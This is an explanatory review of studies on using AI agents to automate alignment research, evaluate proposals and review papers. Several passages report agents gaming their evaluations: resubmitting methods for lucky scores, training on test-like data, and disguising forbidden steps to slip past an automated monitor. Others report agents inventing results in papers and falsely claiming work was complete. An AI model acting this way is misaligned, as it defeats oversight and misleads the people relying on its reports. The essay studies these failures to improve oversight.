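Scores rose for all ten faults. For each, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a test whose contents and name the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also did better than the original models in nearly all audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios and tries to provoke the fault over several turns of conversation with the model. Another AI then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10.

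Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Together these people submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. Each had previously written a paper on at least one of the faults and had up to eight hours per idea. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

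The people, however, could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and learned from each score. This difference matters a great deal because a single failed test reduces a score to zero. For three of the seven faults, no human idea passed the capability checks with a score above zero. An idea could have the right principle and still fail because it had not been tuned. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could search for promising methods that people then refine.

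AI monitors flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it used training data that imitated a test, and in eight, it disguised a forbidden step to get it past the automated reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its fault, and the researchers reported none of the flagged methods.

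This is a much better record than in April, perhaps because the agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers and so had less to exploit. But 2.4% is only the share that the monitors caught. Chen and colleagues add that their agents did not try hard to avoid detection, but that an agent more intent on high scores might.

### Why the best of 150 scores is too high

A method's measured score depends partly on its quality and partly on luck, which comes from random choices during training and the limited number of test questions. Anyone who tries many methods and reports the highest score will tend to select for luck as well as quality.

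Suppose that 150 methods would each truly close 20% of the gap, but their measured scores include normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The highest of the 150 measured scores would average about 28%. With only four methods, roughly the number of human ideas per fault, the highest would average about 23%. The top-scoring method in the larger group would therefore appear about five points better, even though all the methods are equally good.

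Real methods differ in quality, which usually makes the overstatement smaller than in this example. The bias still favours whichever side makes more attempts, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it inflates the agents' result. Even without dishonesty, a researcher who reports the best of 26 equally good attempts will overstate the result about as much as an agent that breaks the rules by resubmitting one model 26 times.

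The remedy is to measure the winner again with a test that wasn't used to choose it. The unseen test did this for the top-scoring methods. But the researchers then used it to choose which of those methods to audit, so it was no longer independent for the ones they chose. They didn't use Petri to select any methods, so it remained independent.

For two of the faults, Chen and colleagues also ran Petri on methods from different points in the ranking. On deception, where lower ratings are safer, the original model was rated 7.5. A mid-ranked method lowered this to 5.4 and the winner lowered it to 5.7, and the difference between the two methods was well within the margin of error. On prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, the original model was rated 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5, and the winner 2.1.

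Most of the safety gain had therefore appeared by the middle of the ranking. Luck in the top scores could partly explain this. Chen and colleagues offer other explanations, including that the small models had little room left to improve and that only a limited amount could be learned from the tests. Eight methods are too few to decide between these explanations. A reviewer who sees an agent climb from the middle of such a ranking to the top should still hesitate before concluding that the model has become safer.

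### What people still have to judge

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the August paper, said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version refers to evaluations that people specify in advance, and its title limits the claim to well-characterized failures. The new wording is more accurate because people made many judgements before the agents started.

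Chen and colleagues chose the ten faults, for example, and decided which tests represented each one. For every test, they read about 25 questions and 25 answers to check that it provoked the intended behaviour. They also decided what would count as the same fault. They treat lying under pressure from a user and lying on instruction as different problems that may need different fixes. Their unseen deception test covers only lying under pressure, so a good result shows that the fix works in new situations of that type, not that the model has become honest in general.

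The results depended heavily on the choice of tests. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on a single test for prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other tests for the same fault, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. The researchers repeated this with jailbreaks, giving each of three teams a different test. All three teams improved on their own test, but almost none of the improvement carried over to the others. A laboratory with only one test would have seen a large gain and could not have known that it barely carried over to other tests.

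A model can also score well on safety by refusing to help with anything. On one jailbreak test, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap on average, while those that passed closed 28.6%. One method left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents' highest-scoring version reached 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. The researchers had expected this problem and added the check beforehand. The April team had not foreseen its agents' shortcuts, and a score does not protect against shortcuts that nobody thought to rule out.

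The capability checks also needed interpretation. For all ten faults, the reported methods made the models worse at following detailed instructions, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 percentage points. All ten methods still passed, because with 200 test prompts the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the check can rule out a collapse but can't certify that a model's abilities are unchanged. Someone has to decide whether a safer model is worth a ten-point loss in following instructions, and the answer depends on the model's intended use.

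Bowkis and colleagues describe this division of labour as typical of early automation and use the April study as an example. Agents optimise a measure, while people judge whether it still reflects what they care about and whether the result will hold outside the experiment. The second judgement is especially difficult in the April study. PGR requires correct labels, which the researchers had because they chose a task with known answers. People supervising a system that knows more than they do would have no such labels, so they could not calculate PGR. Someone must therefore judge whether a small model's mistakes about chatbot replies resemble human mistakes about a very capable AI, which even a PGR of 1 would not show.

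The August team came closer to real conditions by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and achieved an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging than the failed transfer in April, but the score came from Petri, which the agent was optimising for, so it was not an independent test as it had been for the small models. The researchers also did not check whether the improvement would persist after further training on other tasks.

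Some dangerous faults have no test, because they are new or were too rare in weaker models for anyone to build one. Agents then have no score to improve, and the useful work is identifying what might go wrong, which is much closer to conceptual research. Other faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train, but a laboratory that had to wait days for each result could try far fewer. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities.

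## Deciding whether to approve a research direction

Reviewers of a proposal have to guess what the work would find and how much the finding would matter, because they can't inspect the data, rerun the code or check whether the conclusion follows, as they could with a finished study. They also get little feedback on their guesses. If a laboratory approves a bad direction, it may find out after months of work, but if it rejects a good one, nobody does the work that would reveal the mistake.

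Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research as one of the hard-to-supervise tasks. Reviewers have to judge whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the directions together are broad enough. In alignment, reviewers may lack feedback even after the work is done, because a good result on a proxy may be weak evidence about a stronger model.

### Expert ratings before and after the work

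The most direct evidence on how well experts judge proposals comes from two linked studies at Stanford. The first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) to write one proposal each. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. All the proposals were for new prompting methods, which are ways of instructing a language model to get, for example, less biased or more accurate answers. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style so that reviewers could not recognise the AI's prose.

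Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 blind reviews of AI and human research proposals. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the AI proposals 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ones 4.84. Their scores showed no clear difference in feasibility or overall quality. The human proposals were probably not the writers' best ideas, since 37 of the 49 writers came up with theirs during the study.

The reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and compared which proposals each group placed near the top or bottom. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, reviewers for a 2024 machine learning conference, who could see the papers' results, agreed 71.9% of the time. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement scores (0.85) but barely with feasibility scores (0.10).

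In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human proposals and 24 of the AI ones. The researchers received proposals at random within their preferred topics and did not know whether a person or an AI had written them. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 reviewers judged the papers blind.

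| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas' final lead is less certain. It is statistically significant on most measures if each review is counted separately, but on none if each idea is counted once, which is the safer method because reviews of the same paper are not independent. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI proposals, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

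Nothing in these data suggests that approving the top-rated proposals would have selected the best projects. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. With so few projects, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.6 and 0.3, and disagreement among reviewers would make any real relationship look weaker.

The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before the work was done, many reviewers assumed that the method would succeed. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Afterwards, they noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing requirements. Some problems could have been found in the proposals. For example, one AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist. Six AI proposals had promised human evaluations, which the researchers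 replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the main result.

A mid-2024 model wrote the AI proposals, and today's agents may write better ones. Only six of the 43 projects concerned safety. The conditions also made the reviewers' job easier, because three months were enough to find out whether a prompting method worked. There may be no such test for a proposal on how to align a much more capable model.

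### When it helped to give agents a direction

The two Anthropic studies from 2026 also compared ways of choosing directions, and their results seem to conflict. In April, Wen and colleagues had two teams of nine agents work on training a strong model with a weak one's labels. Each agent in the first team started from a different, loosely worded direction, while agents in the second team chose their own. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score.

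The agents without directions soon crowded into a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. To track this, the researchers had Claude sort the ideas into 11 families and calculated the Shannon entropy of the mix:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If nine agents work on nine different families, H is 3.17 bits. If six work on self-training and the other three each work on a different family, H falls to 1.45, and if all nine work on the same family, it is 0. Entropy fell quickly in the team without assigned directions, and assigning directions prevented this collapse.

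The wording of the directions seems to have mattered too. In preliminary tests, agents did much worse when they worked from a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and extra rounds of checking and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work, and committing to them early wasted computing time. The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so a strict human reviewer might have rejected work that turned out well.

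In August, Chen and colleagues gave the agent in each of 30 new runs one idea written by an experienced researcher. The agent had to implement it faithfully and try to improve it, but could then abandon it if another approach was clearly better. In 30 comparison runs on the same seven faults, agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. The team also gave five agents working in parallel five different human ideas, and this did not help either.

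The April directions were broad and spread the agents out, whereas most of the August runs tested a single, specific starting idea. That difference can't fully explain the results, because the test with five different ideas also spread the agents out. The tasks also differed. In April, the existing methods recovered little of the performance gap, so a wide search had much to gain. The August faults already had well-known remedies, and all the agents began with a survey of the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on better answers that it had generated itself, and crowding into one approach does little harm if the approach works. The August agents also used a newer model. No experiment varied these factors one at a time, so the cause of the different results is unclear. The April comparison also had only one team on each side.

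Chen and colleagues caution that their comparison does not test whether human ideas are useful, because every run drew on papers written by people. The human choice of faults and tests also influenced the direction of the research more than any choice of training method did.

Agents in both studies received a score after each attempt and could leave a bad direction within hours. Wen and colleagues suggest that diversity may matter more than "research taste", the ability to sense which ideas will work. This is plausible if the best direction can be identified by its score. Without a score, someone has to judge a write-up from each of the nine directions, and neither study offers evidence about how to choose among them.

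### Why most approved proposals could be flawed

If flawed proposals are common, even fairly good reviewers can approve more flawed proposals than sound ones. Suppose agents submit 100 proposals, of which 20 are sound, and reviewers approve 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones. They approve 16 sound proposals and 24 flawed ones, so 60% of the approved proposals are flawed, even though the reviewers judged 72 of the 100 correctly.

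| Share of flawed proposals that reviewers approve | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved | Flawed share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 8 | 33% |
| 30% | 16 | 24 | 60% |
| 50% | 16 | 40 | 71% |
| 80% | 16 | 64 | 80% |

In the last row, reviewers approve sound and flawed proposals at the same rate. The approved pile then has the same mix as the original one, and approval carries no information. The general rule is

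odds of being sound after approval = odds before × (approval rate for sound work / approval rate for flawed work).

With the original rates, approval raises the odds that a proposal is sound from 1:4 to 2:3, so 60% of approvals are flawed. When most proposals are flawed, learning to reject bad ones helps more than learning to recognise good ones. If the reviewers approved every sound proposal but still approved 30% of the flawed ones, 55% of their approvals would be flawed. If they instead approved only 15% of the flawed proposals and still missed a fifth of the sound ones, that share would fall to 43%.

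The number of proposals matters too. If the agents sent in 200 proposals and still only 20 were sound, equally skilled reviewers would approve 16 sound ones and 54 flawed ones, so 77% of the approved work would be flawed. These rates are invented, and a laboratory would have to estimate its own, which requires carrying out some of the proposals its reviewers rejected.

### Learning more before committing

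A laboratory can rely less on first impressions by approving work in stages. In the earlier example, a team wants to know whether its honesty test works. An agent proposes to train a small model to be dishonest and see whether the test detects it.

Before the work starts, the agent and the reviewer should each write down what they expect and what result would change their minds. They might predict that the test will catch at least 80% of the dishonest answers while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of the honest ones. The August system at Anthropic did part of this. It froze each agent's description of its method before the agent saw any results, and a monitor rejected code that differed from the description in any important way, so the agent could not change its stated reasons afterwards. But the description contained no forecast, and even a correct forecast may be about the wrong measure.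 For example, a model that people deliberately made dishonest may be easier to catch than one that became dishonest by accident. The proposal should therefore also explain why a good score would be evidence about the real danger, although reviewers can assess this explanation only by argument.

The next step is a short pilot that tests the assumption the rest of the project depends on. Wen and colleagues found that agents ran such pilots when they were free to plan their own work, but went straight to full experiments when they had to follow a fixed workflow. In the numerical example, suppose a pilot passes 90% of the approved sound proposals and 40% of the approved flawed ones. About 14 sound proposals and 10 flawed ones remain, and the flawed share falls from 60% to 40%. If a pilot takes 10 hours and a full project takes 100, the total time falls from 4,000 hours to 2,800.

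This pilot also discards one or two sound proposals, and which ones it discards may not be random. In the April study, approaches that used reinforcement learning mostly failed on small models but might have worked on larger ones. A laboratory that runs all its pilots on small models would keep rejecting such approaches.

Reviewers should also decide in advance when a project will stop, since a team that has already spent weeks on an idea can always find a reason to continue. The August agents stopped after 48 hours or when their scores levelled off. But a rule based only on the score can end good work too early. Wen and colleagues describe a training run that fails because its updates grow out of control. A search guided only by scores might drop the direction, while an agent that reads the training log could correct a setting and recover a strong result. Reviewers should therefore require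 a diagnosis before a team abandons an idea. Projects without a score need a fixed budget and a date on which someone outside the team decides whether to continue.

A laboratory can spread its resources over directions that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. If ten projects each have an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being true, that chance is at most 20%.

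Agents don't produce this spread reliably. The Stanford agent generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. Chen and colleagues let agents proceed only with methods that an AI judge considered novel enough. The winning methods became more novel, but in behavioural audits the novel method did worse on sycophancy, though much better on power seeking. Whatever the filter, reviewers may not notice an assumption that several projects share, and they still have to recognise which project succeeded.

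### Using AI to forecast results

AI may be able to predict which experiments will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs to predict which method had done better on most of the tests, and gave it a tool for finding and summarising earlier papers. It chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Models without this training did no better than chance.

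The researchers also asked 25 experts to judge 45 pairs, with five experts on each pair. The majority verdict was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right for 29 (64.4%). The experts spent only about nine minutes on each judgement, and a difference of seven pairs is small. But the experts' result adds to the evidence that experienced researchers find it very hard to predict outcomes from a description.

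Published papers are an imperfect test, since a system could pick up patterns specific to those papers instead of learning what works. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the system on 33 comparisons from the Stanford projects, which were unpublished at the time, and it got 21 right (63.6%). With so few cases, its true accuracy could be anywhere from just under 50% to nearly 80%. Each case also compared a new idea with an existing method, so a forecaster that always favored the existing method might have done well too.

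Newer models need less special training. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) tested forecasts against 2,653 experiments on training and running AI models. Their main forecaster, Claude Opus 5, predicted how much each proposed change would improve a model. They compared its ranking of the changes with the real one, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. Across five research settings, the correlation averaged 0.51 when the forecaster saw no past experiments and 0.77 when it could read records from the same setting. In a separate comparison, records from other settings raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

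These forecasts made it easier to choose experiments. When the model had to pick three of 16 candidates, it lost some of the possible gain if it missed the best one. Records from the same setting reduced this loss by 58% on average. Records also mattered more than the choice of model. On one set of experiments, the weakest of 13 models with records ranked the candidates better than the strongest did without them. This gives laboratories a reason to keep records of failed experiments, which papers usually leave out but agents can log automatically.

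Past results can still mislead. In one case, Wang and colleagues used a simple statistical method that predicts a result from similar past experiments. The method predicted that a change to the training algorithm would help, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. The change made the model worse, since the new setting already used a version of that algorithm. Opus 5 predicted the decline almost exactly without seeing any records.

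This study measured only performance, such as scores in mathematics and coding or how fast a model produced text, and did not measure safety. Bowkis and colleagues consider training a model to predict the results of honesty tests, in the hope that it would learn what makes models behave honestly. They warn that the training would be no better than the tests. If a test measured honesty badly, a laboratory relying on even perfect predictions of its results would fund the projects that scored best on it, whether or not they made models more honest.

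Forecasts are therefore most useful for deciding which pilots to run first on crisp tasks, though even this use needs more evidence. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small, specially trained models can match or beat leading ones at comparing ideas, but acknowledges that its experiments do not measure how much this would help researchers shortlist ideas.

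### Letting AI filter or approve proposals

Agents already make many choices about direction without asking anyone. In Anthropic's August study, each agent ranked a few methods and chose one. An AI monitor had to approve the code before it could run, but it only enforced the rules and did not judge whether the method was worth trying. This was reasonable because the rules were fairly clear, a poor method wasted little computing time, and people could hardly have approved all 1,601 methods one by one.

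Judging merit is harder. The first Stanford study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rank its agent's proposals. The model identified the accepted paper 71.4% of the time when given one accepted and one rejected conference paper, both rewritten as proposals. On the study's own proposals, it agreed with the expert reviewers only 53.3% of the time, and the other AI judges did worse. One of the researchers also ranked the AI proposals by hand and chose 49, of which the model had chosen only 17. The researcher's selection received somewhat higher ratings, but the second Stanford study gives little reason to think that higher ratings meant better research. A laboratory should therefore test a filter against the results of completed projects rather than expert opinion.

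A filter can also narrow the range of research. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews, compared with expert ones, give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty. A filter with this bias would tend to pass tidy variations on known methods and remove unusual ideas before any person saw them.

Adding a human reviewer after the filter helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are sound, and the filter and the reviewer each approve 80% of sound proposals and 30% of flawed ones. The filter alone passes 16 sound proposals and 24 flawed ones, so 60% of those it passes are flawed. If the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the filter's, about 13 sound proposals and 7 flawed ones pass both checks, and the flawed share falls to 36%. If the reviewer makes exactly the same errors as the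 filter, the flawed share stays at 60%, even though every proposal that passes has two approvals.

The risk grows if developers train agents to satisfy the filter. The 2025 forecasting study and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* both suggest using forecasters to reward agents for promising ideas. Agents could then learn to exploit the forecaster's weaknesses, as they can with human judges. Wen and colleagues checked their forecaster for 289 possible biases. For 34 of them, its accuracy fell below 62% when the suspect feature pointed to the wrong answer. One of these was a preference for more complex ideas. Accuracy of about 61% in these cases is still better than chance, but an agent rewarded for scoring well with the forecaster would have a reason to make its proposals more complicated.

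A laboratory can look for wrongly rejected ideas by running pilots on a random sample of what the filter discards. The sample has to be fairly large. In the example, four of the 60 rejected proposals are sound, so the laboratory would need to try about 15 to expect to find one. The pilots also won't reveal the filter's error rate unless someone can tell whether a completed project succeeded. If nobody can, AI systems could still raise specific objections to proposals for people to consider, but a laboratory would have no good basis for letting them approve or reject the work alone.

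## Reviewing a finished piece of AI research

A finished project gives a reviewer more to inspect than a proposal does, since the paper usually comes with code, logs and raw results. The paper is the easiest of these to read but can be the least informative. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that reviewers have long taken clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, and thorough description as a sign of a thorough method. That worked well enough while good writing took effort. Now anyone can generate competent academic prose on demand, so Kostakos wants reviewers to ignore most of the writing.

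### Agents on questions that researchers had already studied

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet public. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation. The agents could not look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

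One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about "personas", the stable patterns of behaviour that language models show. The agent had to find out whether people can break a persona down into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. This matters for safety because a persona can affect how readily a model cheats. The other question, from the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples they started with. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect a fall in accuracy, ignore harmless changes in the data, and use something special about how these models work.

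Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI use, further credit for computing hardware, and web access. The agents did the engineering almost entirely alone. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Apart from setting up accounts and files, the team stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for more readable prose.

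The graders rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the paper on tables a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could, which he called "a huge leap". David Africa, who graded the personas paper, found the experimental choices bizarre and thought the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. He also described the prose as "dense and heavily hedged, often to the point of obscuring what was actually done". Long research runs, at least, don't yet produce the uniformly good writing that Kostakos describes, and bad writing can keep reviewers from noticing a bad method.

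Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents then dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and didn't look for another, although it had more than 100 hours left. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments, so the papers became more honest but had less and less to report.

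Kirgis and colleagues sort these problems into five recurring failures:

- poor judgement about what makes research good enough to publish
- unimaginative responses to flaws in the design
- failure to abandon a dead end and start again
- a poor sense of the available time and money (both agents spent less than half of their AI credit)
- drift away from instructions, including a page limit that both papers broke

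The team repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents, and saw nearly all of the same failures. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake from the first, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left. But it found and used data that had changed naturally, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes.

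Two projects are too few to establish how often agents fail at open-ended research. The graders were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design and interpretation. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found no answer, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Still, the low scores were not borderline. Outside experts can check the agent's paper on personas, but the team withheld its paper on tables because the original study was not yet public.

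### What graders gain from knowing the answer

An ordinary conference reviewer may have a few hours for a paper, may not specialise in its subject, and does not have to verify every line. NeurIPS tested its review process in 2014 and 2021 by giving the same papers to two committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

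Someone who has already worked on the question knows which approaches look promising but fail, how much data a convincing test needs, and which existing methods a new one has to beat, so they can more easily notice what a paper leaves out. If an agent claims that no alarm of a certain kind can work, an ordinary reviewer has to find the gap in the argument, while a grader who has built a working one already knows the claim is false.

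Yet the main objections in this study didn't require that knowledge. The agents' own AI reviewers had raised many of them, including the point that six failed signals don't show that every signal will fail. But the reviewers listed the serious flaws among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The human graders were better at recognising which flaws were fatal.

A laboratory can use shadow evaluations to find out what its agents can do, but it can't review most new alignment research this way because nobody knows the answer yet. On an open question about a more capable model, even the best available reviewer is in some ways more like the conference reviewer than like Nguyen or Africa.

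### Papers that do not match their experiments

The two rejected papers were at least honest. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent (a helper given work by the main agent) invented or misreported a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check its subagents' work and caught all five.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a much worse record in a larger set of papers. The researchers had three agents choose topics, run experiments and write 117 papers across 13 areas of computer science, at about $9 per paper. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts scored them first. Other AI reviewers then scored them with access to the code and logs, and two of the researchers checked each paper against its files.

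| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 10, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score out of 10, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that did not match their code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false or faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

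Claude Code's manuscripts, judged alone, matched the average human submission to ICLR, another leading conference, which scored 5.42. Once the researchers had looked at the files, none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. Some mismatches between the manuscripts and the files were small, such as a setting in the text that differed from the one in the code. Others were inventions, including results that no experiment had produced and comparisons the agent had never run.

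The fall in scores is weaker evidence than the direct checks, because the two sets of scores come from different AI reviewers. The manuscript-only reviewer was also bad at judging human-written papers, scoring accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while the gap among the conference's human reviewers was 1.52 points. Its high scores may therefore be partly due to its poor judgment, not just the missing files.

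Codex rarely misreported anything, but its research was often weak because it ran a small pilot, accurately described it as one, and stopped there. A reviewer who checked only for fabrication would pass most of these papers. Zhang and colleagues also gave Codex faster hardware for the same topics, but its average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26.

Inventing a result in research is like falsely reporting that a coding task is finished. The developers measured cheating and false completion claims by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on tasks that nobody could have completed, so their figures are weak evidence about ordinary work. The 117 papers are closer to ordinary research, but older models produced them on small budgets. The Opus 4.8 agents had a newer model, far more money and instructions to double-check, any of which could explain their cleaner record. They could still mislead a hurried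 reader about whether the work was done. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again.

### What to check, and in what order

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort and can end the review early. Suppose an agent trains a small model to lie and, based on that model, reports that an honesty test catches 90% of dishonest answers.

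The reviewer should first ask whether the claim follows from the experiment, assuming every reported number is correct. If the small model lied only about historical facts, the result is little evidence about a model that lies about its own intentions. This check takes some thought but no computing time, and it would have been enough to reject the paper on tables. It also catches metrics that don't measure what they are supposed to. In the personas project, Africa suspected that one metric was circular, and an AI reviewer asked how a fixed list of words could measure wordiness rather than topic.

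The reviewer next checks that the paper, the code and the logs match. This catches invented numbers, missing comparisons and settings that changed along the way. Chen and colleagues built part of this check into their August study, because the agents produced more methods than people could inspect by rerunning them. The system froze a short paper in advance that gave the agent's reasons, training objective, data and settings but no results, and later posted it unchanged with the score. An AI monitor rejected code that differed from the paper, and it also rejected any method whose paper left out a detail needed to reproduce the run. Approval covered only that exact version of the code, so the agent needed a new approval after any edit. The scoring program would not run without one.

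A frozen method paper can't show that the method is any good. It also doesn't cover the agent's conclusions, because the agent writes it before reaching any. The reviewer still has to trace the final claims back to the logged results.

The reviewer should then look at the controls, meaning the comparisons that rule out other explanations. For the honesty test, one control would be a second model that received the same amount of training on truthful answers. If the test flags that model too, it is detecting the extra training and not the lies. The personas agent's main claim failed when the agent added a control that gave a rival method the same training budget as its own. Zhang and colleagues noticed a related weakness in all three of their agents, which tended to compare their methods with older ones even when their papers mentioned newer ones. This can make a method look like an advance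 only because its competitors are out of date.

A result that passes these checks may still hold only for the data the agent worked with. For example, the alarm that the Toronto question produced had a main score of 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones. This score is the probability that the alarm would rank a harmful change above a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the honesty test, someone other than the agent should choose new topics and a different model, and the agent should not see them in advance.

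An independent rerun is the check that takes the most resources. Rerunning the same code with different random starting points shows whether the result was luck. This can take little work, since the agents in the shadow evaluation supplied code for reproducing every result in their papers. But the same code will repeat the same bugs, and catching those requires someone to rebuild the experiment from the written description. A rerun also can't repair a bad inference. Repeating the Toronto experiments perfectly would show the same six signals failing, but it still wouldn't justify the conclusion that no signal can work.

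### When work arrives faster than people can review it

Agents can write papers much faster than people can check them. Kostakos warns that one author can generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. The best evidence on what reviewers do under this pressure comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests that each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it joins the main version.

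The company reached its goal after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level because more people were also submitting code. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review.

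AI took on much of the extra work. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

Percentages understate the change because the total was growing. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the shares apply to those totals, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so the total amount of careful review increased. But the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

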